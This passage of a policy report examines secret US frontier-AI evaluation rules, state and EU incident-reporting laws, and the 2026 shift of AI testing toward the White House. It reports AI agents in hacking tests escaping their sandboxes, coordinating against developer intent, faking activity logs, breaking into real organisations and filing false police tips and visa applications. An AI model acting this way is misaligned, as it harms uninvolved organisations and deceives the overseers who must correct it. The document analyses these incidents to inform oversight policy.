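*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that a first response in mid-September ran to 132 pages and revealed very little. Protect Democracy narrowed its request on 15 September. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite an agreement between the two sides in September. The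 government had to provide an index of the withheld records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises.

| Records | Date | Pages | Grounds for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cyber threats, internal deliberation |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
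| 28 messages to developers naming trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the same law, business secrets |

The grounds for withholding the framework are hard to reconcile with what officials did in August. The national security exemption protects classified information, but the White House official had implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. The deliberative exemption protects papers that stay inside the government, but officials had gone through the framework with several companies. No court ruling on these points had become public as of early November.

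The messages in the index about partners for a "covered" model began on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework and the deadline for the benchmark, so officials were using the category, or at least the word, before the rules that define it were due. The messages continued until 17 September, which is better evidence that the partner system was operating than anything officials had said in public. In late August the NSA's deputy director had declined to say which companies were taking part or whether any had lent the agency an unreleased model.

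The government also said it draws the partners from confidential customer lists that companies submit to Cairncross's office. If those lists are the only source, an organisation that isn't already a customer may never be considered. That could rule out many of the small water plants that would need a warning about Alder's model.

### What secrecy protects, and what it costs

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. Hard hacking tasks would show attackers which methods work, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model on them. A foreign government could also use a list of trusted partners to choose whom to steal from, since each partner has access to a model that is not for sale.

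Confidentiality may also make developers more forthcoming. The Congressional Research Service expects companies in the programme to face probing questions about their models' design and training data, which few would answer if competitors might read the replies. Some kinds of sharing may require secrecy, but OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 work with CAISI and UK AISI did not, since both companies published accounts of it. The service also warned that a government store of sensitive model details is a target for hackers.

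None of these arguments for hiding the procedures is very strong. Knowing how to appeal, or what makes a hospital eligible for early access, would not help anyone attack a network. The government's best defence is that the seven pages mix procedure with sensitive detail. Outsiders cannot check that, but a judge could read the document in private and order a partial release.

Secrecy also excludes the people most likely to notice a mistake. Outsiders could spot the contradictory scores in the 2024 report on o1 because the institutes had published it. Far fewer people would see a similar mistake in a classified assessment. A benchmark also contains assumptions about which attacks matter. These can be wrong, as Israeli intelligence's were in 1973, and more careful testing won't reveal the error.

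### A proposal for independent assessors

Mingyan (Iris) Liu, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with nobody outside who could catch an error. Liu proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These nonprofit laboratories, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work for the government under long-term contracts. They would evaluate the model, and cleared officials would still make the final decision. The government uses outside assessors in a similar way before it approves a cloud service.

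The centers already have secure buildings and cleared staff, so the benchmark could stay classified. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Liu also wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, without naming the organisations that qualify.

Liu concedes that another layer of review would take time and money, but says the cost is manageable because the centers already work for the Pentagon. That addresses the money better than the time, since 30 days may not be enough if the assessors need several weeks and the NSA wants to check their work.

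The centers' independence is also limited. They don't need the developers' money, but the government funds them, and the NSA belongs to the department that would appoint them. One of Liu's candidates, a center at the Institute for Defense Analyses, does its research for the NSA. Such an assessor could still catch a technical mistake, like a missing test for industrial controllers, but it would be less likely to tell its main customer that the threshold was in the wrong place.

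## Incidents and the laws that require reports, 2026

In the summer of 2026 governments began to learn about frontier models from accidents as well as from tests. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computer systems while the companies were testing the models' hacking skill, and both companies announced the break-ins in late July. Neither announcement mentions telling a government.

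### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its servers without a human directing it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been running a hard hacking test on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and on a research model it never planned to release. Its staff had switched off the filters that normally block risky hacking, and the test computers were not supposed to have open internet access.

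According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up on them. They found a way onto the internet and looked for the answers on other companies' systems. They also left each other messages on an internal server and divided up the work, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. By 12 July they had administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, that about 1,200 agents found the messages and 700 joined the attack.

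None of this raised the agents' scores, so an official who saw only the test results would have learned nothing about the break-in. UK AISI had cautioned that its simulated networks had no defenders, which left open how agents would fare against a defended network. Hugging Face had a security team, which detected and stopped the intruders, but only after they had got in. The scores that CAISI and UK AISI have published come from separate attempts, so they could not have shown what hundreds of agents do when they pool their work.

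OpenAI could have noticed earlier. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the server they were using. Security staff opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, and the hacking tests resumed. By OpenAI's account, the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. The agents had a new message board by 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems three days later.

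Those leaders are the closest parallel in the AI record to the New York FBI agent of 2001. They could have stopped the tests, and colleagues knew something that might have persuaded them to. The information failed to reach them within a single company, like the message lost in a team chat at Alder, the invented developer. But the evidence comes only from OpenAI. Two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at the company's invitation and examined only the period from 26 June to 13 July. Mission Local reports that they also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated or fixed the problem. Nobody outside the company has checked whether the leaders would have acted differently in July if they had known what the team saw in May.

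### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that on 23 July staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs and stopped all hacking tests. By 24 July they had found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations. The instructions had told Claude that it had no internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other and left a connection open.

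In one case Claude attacked a company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another it published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In the third it broke into a company's application, concluded that the target was real and stopped. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed anything.

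The search had missed a fourth case. In August, staff gathering records for METR found more runs with internet access, including a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour doesn't match its developer's intentions. In September it reported that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and wrote that it should have avoided "making such strong claims about what Claude believed". An official who read only the July account might have concluded that companies needed better network settings, but the September account points to a fault in the models. A fast report can pass on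 a mistaken diagnosis, so a reporting duty needs a follow-up to correct it.

### A government test that went wrong

UK AISI found out about another incident before the developers did, because it was running the test. It had given models a capture-the-flag challenge on a simulated network and had deliberately left internet access on, as it did in all its hacking tests at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

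OpenAI's models had a smaller part. OpenAI says that the test started on 25 July and that UK AISI told it on 3 August of 19 events, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI published its own report the next day, at most ten days after the first event, which is quick. But the test started four days after OpenAI's public warning and two days after Anthropic halted its own hacking tests. UK AISI has since stopped leaving internet access on by default.

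### False forms on government websites

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a milder set of problems, some on websites run by American federal, state and local agencies. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting sensitive forms, reaching data that a website had restricted, running commands on a server and getting around limits on its own web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal and withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request.

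On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a form indicating that the sender might know something about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them. They then found it in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

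The other agency was the State Department. According to an official cited in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), a test model had submitted 20 false visa applications through the department's public form, one in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them.

### Where the time went

The table lists the steps in four disclosures, with the number of days since the previous dated step in brackets. The government has dated Anthropic's discovery only to "late September", so day counts involving that date are based on an assumed range of 21 to 30 September.

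| Incident | First event | Developer found it | Affected body told | Government told | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July (8) | 21 July (2) | Not mentioned in July | 21 July (0) |
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | April | 24 July (85–114) | 27 July (3) | Not mentioned in July | 30 July (3) |
| False police tip | 18 July | Late September (65–74) | 7 October (7–16) | White House, by 9 October | 9 October (2) |
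| False visa applications | May | Late September (113–152) | 8 October (8–17) | The same notice | 9 October (1) |

CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date on which Anthropic told the police.

In every case, the longest delay came before the developer discovered the incident. The developer took at least six months to find the January break-in. Once a company knew what its model had done, it told the affected organisation within about two weeks, and in July within three days. OpenAI's eight days would be longer if counted from late May, when one team had already seen the warning signs.

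The affected bodies could seldom have found out on their own. The police had the false tip in their records and the State Department had the applications in its system, but neither record showed that an AI model had sent them. Roberta Wohlstetter's point about noise applies here, since a false tip on a public website looks like all the other false tips. Only the developer's logs could identify the sender, and nobody at the developer was reading them closely enough.

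Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had publicly announced its own incident two days earlier. If OpenAI had only reported the incident confidentially to a government office, Anthropic might never have heard about it, and the April break-ins might have gone undiscovered.

### Who has to report what

In July, no federal law required any of these reports, because President Trump had ended the duty to report test results in January 2025. The classified testing framework of August 2026 gives the government up to 30 days with a model before its release. The framework has no process for companies to publicly report harm a model causes before its release, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

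After Anthropic's October disclosure, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force under Jay Clayton, said that reporting and repairing such incidents was "not optional" and told all AI companies to disclose incidents "immediately". Their statement cited no statute and named no penalty, as Curi and colleagues note, and it did not define an incident. Companies may well comply, but a company unsure whether to report a minor event has no written rule to consult.

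Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have laws that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has required reports of serious incidents since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, explains how to make them.

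| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of frontier models | Large frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | The same definition | The same definition | A serious incident, which under the code includes serious cybersecurity breaches |
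| Deadline or special feature | 15 days | 72 hours | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | A state agency | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Passing it on | Incident reports may go to the federal government | Untested before 2027 | Limits on sharing internal-risk assessments | To countries outside the EU under confidentiality agreements |

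In New York, the duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

### Would the laws have covered the summer's incidents?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under state law. According to Mission Local, the law also did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, or one in May in which agents hijacked a German website. Reuters tied the May incident to OpenAI.

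The reason is how the laws define a critical safety incident. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the three state laws use the same definition, which has four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. No such harm occurred at Hugging Face.

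The fourth category does not require an injury, but an incident must meet three conditions. The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. It must have done so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. And the episode must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought OpenAI's case might meet the first two conditions but would have the most trouble with the third. Better hacking ability raises the potential for harm, but so do most improvements in AI, and this break-in was far from causing mass casualties.

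They wrote in July, when public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the report from METR and Redwood Research described agents faking parts of their own activity logs. That is fairly strong evidence of deception, and it emerged more than two weeks after the state had told legislators that the law didn't apply. Arnold and Llerena object to this order of events. A report should produce the facts that show how serious an incident was, but the definition requires the company to establish those facts before it has to report.

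The deadlines would have made little difference in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI connected its models to it on 20 July and published on 21 July, before New York's 72-hour limit would have expired on 23 July or California's 15-day limit on 4 August. A 72-hour limit would have mattered for Anthropic's false police tip, because the company took at least a week to tell the police, but it would have shortened a delay of more than two months by only days. A deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so even a shorter one would not speed up discovery, which took longest.

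An auditor who asked to see how the company searches its test logs might have found in May that nobody was looking for signs of internet access. Illinois will require audits only from 2028. California legislators have passed a voluntary scheme for approved auditors and a register of them, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026).

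The EU rules probably covered the Hugging Face case. The code of practice asks companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, which would have made the deadline 25 July. The AI Act mainly covers models on the European market. OpenAI's research model was never for sale, but GPT-5.6 Sol was, and it also copied private data from Hugging Face. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI sent the AI Office a report.

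A report under the state laws would also have contained little. Arnold and Llerena note that the laws require not much more than the date and a short summary. They list what an official would need to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the company took to notice, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. An answer to that last question would have revealed the late-May sighting. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have the power to ask such questions and to investigate when the answers are inadequate.

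### Summaries of internal risk, and employees who speak up

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could include the kind of finding that an incident report leaves out. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, developers must send them every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and give notice of in writing. This is the only American rule now in force that requires regular reports to a government about models that are not for sale.

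Alder's model took over a pump controller overnight. It harmed no one and didn't deceive anyone, since the engineer had given it the controller, so the result is not a critical safety incident in any of the three states. It might appear in Alder's next quarterly summary, up to three months later. But the law requires a summary of "any assessment", so if Alder never assessed the risk, it has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty of this kind rewards a company for assessing less, unless the law also sets a minimum standard for assessments.

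SB 53, as published by Counsel Stack, lets California pass incident reports and employees' reports to the federal government after strongly considering trade secrets and security. The clause does not list the internal-risk summaries. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some state laws restrict sharing these summaries, since they are the documents most likely to matter for national security. California could receive a summary that mentioned pump controllers without CISA learning of it.

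If Alder kept quiet, the engineer could report the danger herself. SB 53 protects employees from retaliation for such reports only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this narrow scope to late amendments. An engineer who works on safety tests would probably qualify, but one who builds debugging tools and happened to leave a model running might not, and she would have to guess whether the law covered her before she spoke. The employees who first notice something strange are often not the ones whose job is to look for it. In May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed the problem there, but no one has said publicly what that team's job was.

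### California's first year

Outsiders have little information about how SB 53 is working. The state keeps the reports confidential and exempts them from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year, and the first is due in 2027. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". She added that when the law passed, no frontier company had a model that met its reporting thresholds.

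*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study led by Scott Singer, is the most substantial review of SB 53 so far. It describes the law as a way to generate evidence, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and the state gains some power to check them. The study calls SB 53 a critical first step but concludes that California still has to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. It lists how incident information is sorted among the design choices that will shape the system for years. These conclusions are mild, given that models broke into real companies over the summer and the law required no report. Some of the study's writers have since moved to Anthropic or to the Office of Emergency Services, so they know the system well but are not detached from it.

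A spokesperson for the office defended the law's narrow scope, telling Mission Local that it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This makes some sense, since an office that received every failed test and blocked login would have more irrelevant reports to search through, and developers would spend time on paperwork that nobody read. But the Hugging Face break-in was far from routine, and OpenAI itself called it unprecedented.

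The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company asked for a stricter law after the July break-ins. OpenAI has a practical reason to want one. Arnold and Llerena point out that under a voluntary system, the companies that disclose the most attract the most scrutiny. A rule would put their quieter competitors in the same position. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes by 16 November, including wider incident reporting and compulsory independent checks. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

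### Several receivers: new gaps or a safeguard?

By January 2027 a developer may have to report a serious incident to California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, and the White House expects to be told as well. Each office will have all or part of the information, but the state offices can't call on the NSA's hackers or CISA's contacts at power and water companies. Arnold and Llerena think a report is much less useful if it stays in a state agency with limited authority, since the federal government will lead whenever national security is at stake. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, goes further and thinks the federal government should do the regulating. On this view the new laws recreate the fragmentation that investigators found after 2001, with more agencies that are farther apart.

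One argument for sending reports to several offices is that a single reporting duty can end suddenly, as the federal one did when a new president ended it on his first day. A new federal administration cannot repeal a California statute that quickly, although the Justice Department has a task force that challenges state AI laws. Separate offices can also catch what others overlook. If each of four offices independently had a 30% chance of recognising an important report, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or about 76%.

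The independence of the four is doubtful, though, because all of them would be reading the same company's account. Three states also copied the same definition, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably fall outside all three laws. The EU code differs, so it adds more protection than a fourth state with the same law would.

Most of the remaining risk is that the agencies receiving reports won't share them with each other. SB 53 doesn't prohibit California from forwarding incident reports to CISA, but it doesn't require it to. The law also lets the state accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. That would save companies from filing a second report, but it could leave the state dependent on federal officials to learn of incidents. The AI Act lets the European Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators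 that have signed a confidentiality agreement. Arnold and Llerena urge the United States to sign one, and they also recommend that states brief their own governors and legislatures.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the text sets no deadlines, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The call therefore does not entitle American agencies to the alerts, although the American companies that signed can still warn them directly.

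## US testing moves under the White House, September to November 2026

As more offices began receiving reports, the White House also took a larger part in testing models. The Commerce Department, the NSA, CISA and several other offices had shared the federal work on frontier models since 2023. In autumn 2026 President Trump set up a task force to coordinate that work, and officials brought the Commerce Department's testing center closer to the president's staff.

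### A renamed center without a permanent director

On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Agencies must use the new term, or "SI", in official communications (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). By 12 October the testing center, CAISI, had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

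Collin Burns lost his job as the center's director in April after four days, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has also been acting director since then, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News.

The same story puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's, which implies roughly $80 million for UK AISI. Anthropic spent nearly $20,000 on a thousand runs of Mythos Preview against a single operating system, so about 500 searches of that size would use up the center's annual budget, leaving nothing for staff. The government spends more than this on testing, because other agencies lend specialists and equipment through the TRAINS Taskforce and the NSA pays for its own tests.

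### Who supervises the center

In about April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage CAISI. The Information attributed this to a senior Commerce Department official, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises its story. The Information also reported on 12 October, citing a White House official, that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

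On 8 November the Associated Press described a looser arrangement, in which CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who feared repercussions for current staff. The accounts all describe a shift toward the White House, but they do not establish whether the three officials have moved or whether the White House can overrule the center's findings. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI.

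If Lutnick's invitation does date from April, Cairncross was already one of the people Lutnick had asked to manage the center when he and other officials reportedly told it in June to stop publishing on AI models. The instruction behind the pause in the center's reports would then have come from a supervisor rather than a rival office.

### What the center has stopped publishing

The Associated Press also reported that the center "has stopped publishing its research", but that does not hold for the whole autumn. On 24 November, 16 days after the story appeared, CAISSI released a draft guide to uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

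The guide helps other testers run studies, but it doesn't report what any particular model can do. CAISI still publishes methods, but officials paused its reports on particular models in June. Two reports on Chinese models came out in July anyway, and members of Congress began asking about the paused reports in August.

The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where researchers at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards. Unlike crash data, however, details of a hacking test can help an attacker. The center could still publish overall scores, as it did for American models in its reports on Chinese ones.

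### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other three leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (the consumer protection and competition agency); Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who led the negotiations with Anthropic over Claude. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

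None of the six leaders runs the NSA, CISA or the testing center. They should have little trouble getting the NSA's assessments, because Clayton oversees the agency as part of the intelligence community and Michael works in the department it belongs to. CISA and the Commerce Department have no comparable link to the group.

The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) points out that Trump did not explain what powers the Force would have. So far it rests mainly on an accord that AI executives signed at the White House in late September. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and the administration has not explained how it will check compliance. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, counts six frontier developers among the participants and reports that Clayton may let the industry create a self-regulatory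 body for safety and security standards. Clayton knows that model well from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the brokerage industry's self-regulator. Unless such a body had a duty to pass on what it learned about AI capabilities, it would be one more office between developers and the government.

The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle the technology. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, and did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton and Cairncross will run a working group on the accord.

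Michael's task, which matters most for the flow of information, is to build a system through which developers give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. If it works, it will be the first regular federal channel for such reports since Trump ended the reporting duty in January 2025. It could also cover kinds of incidents that fell outside California's law.

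Developers may hesitate to report to the Force. Michael wrote the memorandum that justified labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic is still fighting that label in court. After seeing this, a company might report only what it expects to become public anyway. But on 9 October, five days after Trump created the Force, Anthropic contacted it about the false visa applications and the other incidents on government websites. The Force's leaders replied publicly that they would not tolerate delay. Anthropic published its own account the same day, so the episode shows that the company knew whom to contact but reveals little about what it would do with a finding it preferred to keep quiet.

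The Force may have recognised the problem. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post on a software vendor's website, reports that the Force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. That would address the complaint that developers who disclose more attract more scrutiny. Ferguson's presence could help, since his commission is one of the agencies companies would fear.

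### The request to keep models from British testers

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. City AM and other British outlets reported it the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from Cairncross's office and that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg.

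A senior administration official explained to Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before the companies shared their models with partners, and said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". Earlier events do not fit that claim well. UK AISI had Claude Mythos Preview before its launch in April, when several American agencies were still waiting for it, and nobody reported an American objection at the time.

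Anthropic did not give UK AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, and said in its announcement that the model was available only to a set of American organisations. It also wrote that it was working with the US government to extend access to "domestic and international partners as quickly as possible". The request probably explains its decision, although Anthropic has not confirmed this and declined to comment to Politico. But UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, as the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, pointed out in September, according to Koopman (2026), in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*. OpenAI may have given UK AISI access before the request, or after American testers had finished. It declined to comment to Bloomberg. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports two occasions within a month on which Anthropic did not submit a model,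 but Stan and Koopman name only Mythos 5.1.

Britain's known loss is therefore early access to one model. British officials could not test it independently before launch, and British companies could not use it to search for flaws in their own systems. Britain kept its agreements and its access to OpenAI's models, and de Zoete described the institute's relationships with all frontier developers as strong.

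On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, so American developers could again give UK AISI models before release. The reversal does not require any company to do so. Reuters interpreted the change as a softer stance on international AI safety work in a summary carried by The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters when the summary appeared. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that Britain planned to press for tougher AI security and international regulation.

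The American reason had some merit, because a model that finds flaws quickly is most dangerous before defenders have used it, and each additional organisation with access is another target for thieves. But if American agencies tested first and used the full 30 days that the classified framework allows, British testers would start on the day the first partners received the model. Even UK AISI's lightest round of tests would finish too late to affect that release. The two governments could instead test at the same time, as they did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024.

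### What the reform after 9/11 changed

Clayton's post, Director of National Intelligence, was itself created to bring together evidence held by different agencies. Until 2004 the head of the CIA was also supposed to oversee the other intelligence agencies. After the 9/11 Commission's report, Congress gave that job to a separate director and wrote into law the National Counterterrorism Center, where analysts from many agencies could read one another's reports.

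The director of national intelligence got less power than the 9/11 Commission had wanted. Most of the intelligence budget goes to agencies inside the Pentagon, including the NSA, and a clause in the 2004 act protects the authority of department heads. Three directors served between 2005 and 2010. The third, Dennis Blair, tried to choose some of the senior American intelligence representatives abroad, who had traditionally been CIA station chiefs, and the White House sided with the CIA. The Force has vaguer powers than the director and could also lose disputes with the agencies it coordinates.

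An early test of the new system came on 25 December 2009, when Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner near Detroit with a bomb that failed to go off properly. His father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria about him a month before. US agencies also had reports that al Qaeda's branch in Yemen was planning an attack. A White House review found that analysts at both the counterterrorism center and the CIA had access to the relevant intelligence, but nobody connected it. The Senate Intelligence Committee listed 14 points of failure in 2010 and concluded that the center was not organised adequately to do its job.

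In June 2001 a CIA analyst refused to answer an FBI agent's question about a future hijacker. In 2009 there was no such refusal. The reform seems to have made sharing easier, but the evidence was then lost because nobody recognised what it meant. Sharing did work in September 2009, when the NSA intercepted an email about explosives from Najibullah Zazi, who was preparing to attack the New York subway, and passed it to the FBI, which stopped him. But other changes after 2001, including new rules on sharing between intelligence officers and criminal investigators, could explain that success as easily as the new director could.

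Scholars disagreed from the start about whether to centralise. Richard Betts doubted in 1978 that reorganisation could prevent warning failures. Richard Posner, a federal judge who wrote about intelligence reform, argued in 2005 that adding layers of hierarchy would slow information down and narrow the range of opinions that reached the top.

### Independent judgments and political pressure

The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons shows what separate agencies can add. Most of them thought Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. The Energy Department's specialists, who knew centrifuges best, thought the tubes were probably for something else, and the State Department's intelligence bureau found no compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Both dissents proved right. They survived because the two departments had their own analysts, though policymakers followed the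 majority.

Political pressure is the other danger, and Clayton's office has recent experience of it. In spring 2025 the National Intelligence Council, which works for the director, judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua's operations in the United States. This contradicted a claim Trump had used to justify deportations. In May his director at the time, Tulsi Gabbard, removed the council's acting chair and his deputy. Her office said the dismissals were part of an effort to end the politicisation of intelligence. Whichever side was right, analysts elsewhere learned that they could lose their jobs over an unwelcome finding.

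Critics quoted by ABC News fear that CAISSI's findings could be altered or softened to suit the tech industry. No public report describes a White House official changing one, but the administration could have a motive. It has a legal fight with one leading developer and good relations with others, and it has promised that the United States will lead the world in AI. A test that found a favoured company's model unsafe, or a Chinese model ahead, would embarrass it. Staff in a Commerce Department office with its own publications could put such a result on record, but while publication is paused, an official could suppress it simply by not releasing it.

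A rough calculation can weigh the gains and losses from centralising testing. Suppose Alder, the invented developer, has a model that can take over pump controllers, and any competent team has a 60% chance of detecting this. In the divided system, two teams test separately, and each team's finding has a 50% chance of reaching the official who can act. In the centralised system, a single White House office passes on 90% of findings.

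| Arrangement | Chance that the official hears of the ability |
|---|---|
| Two teams, separate routes | 51% |
| One team, White House route | 54% |
| Two teams, White House route | 76% |
| Two teams, White House route that holds back a third of what it would have delivered | 50% |

Merging the teams gains almost nothing, because better delivery of findings only makes up for losing a second chance to find the ability. Keeping both teams and combining their results gains a great deal, but the whole gain is lost if the office then withholds a third of those findings. The numbers are invented, and two teams that share tools and assumptions would miss more of the same things than the table implies. The table still suggests that officials can centralise the reporting of results without centralising the tests.

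By this reasoning, the plan for CAISSI has an advantage. Executive Order 14409 already makes Cairncross and Kratsios advisers to the NSA director on which models are covered. If CAISSI's senior staff report to them too, the same two men will hear from both sets of testers. They could then notice if the NSA had found an ability in Alder's model that CAISSI had missed. The request concerning Britain had the opposite effect, because it removed an outside team whose results the two governments could have compared before launch.

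### Attention and money

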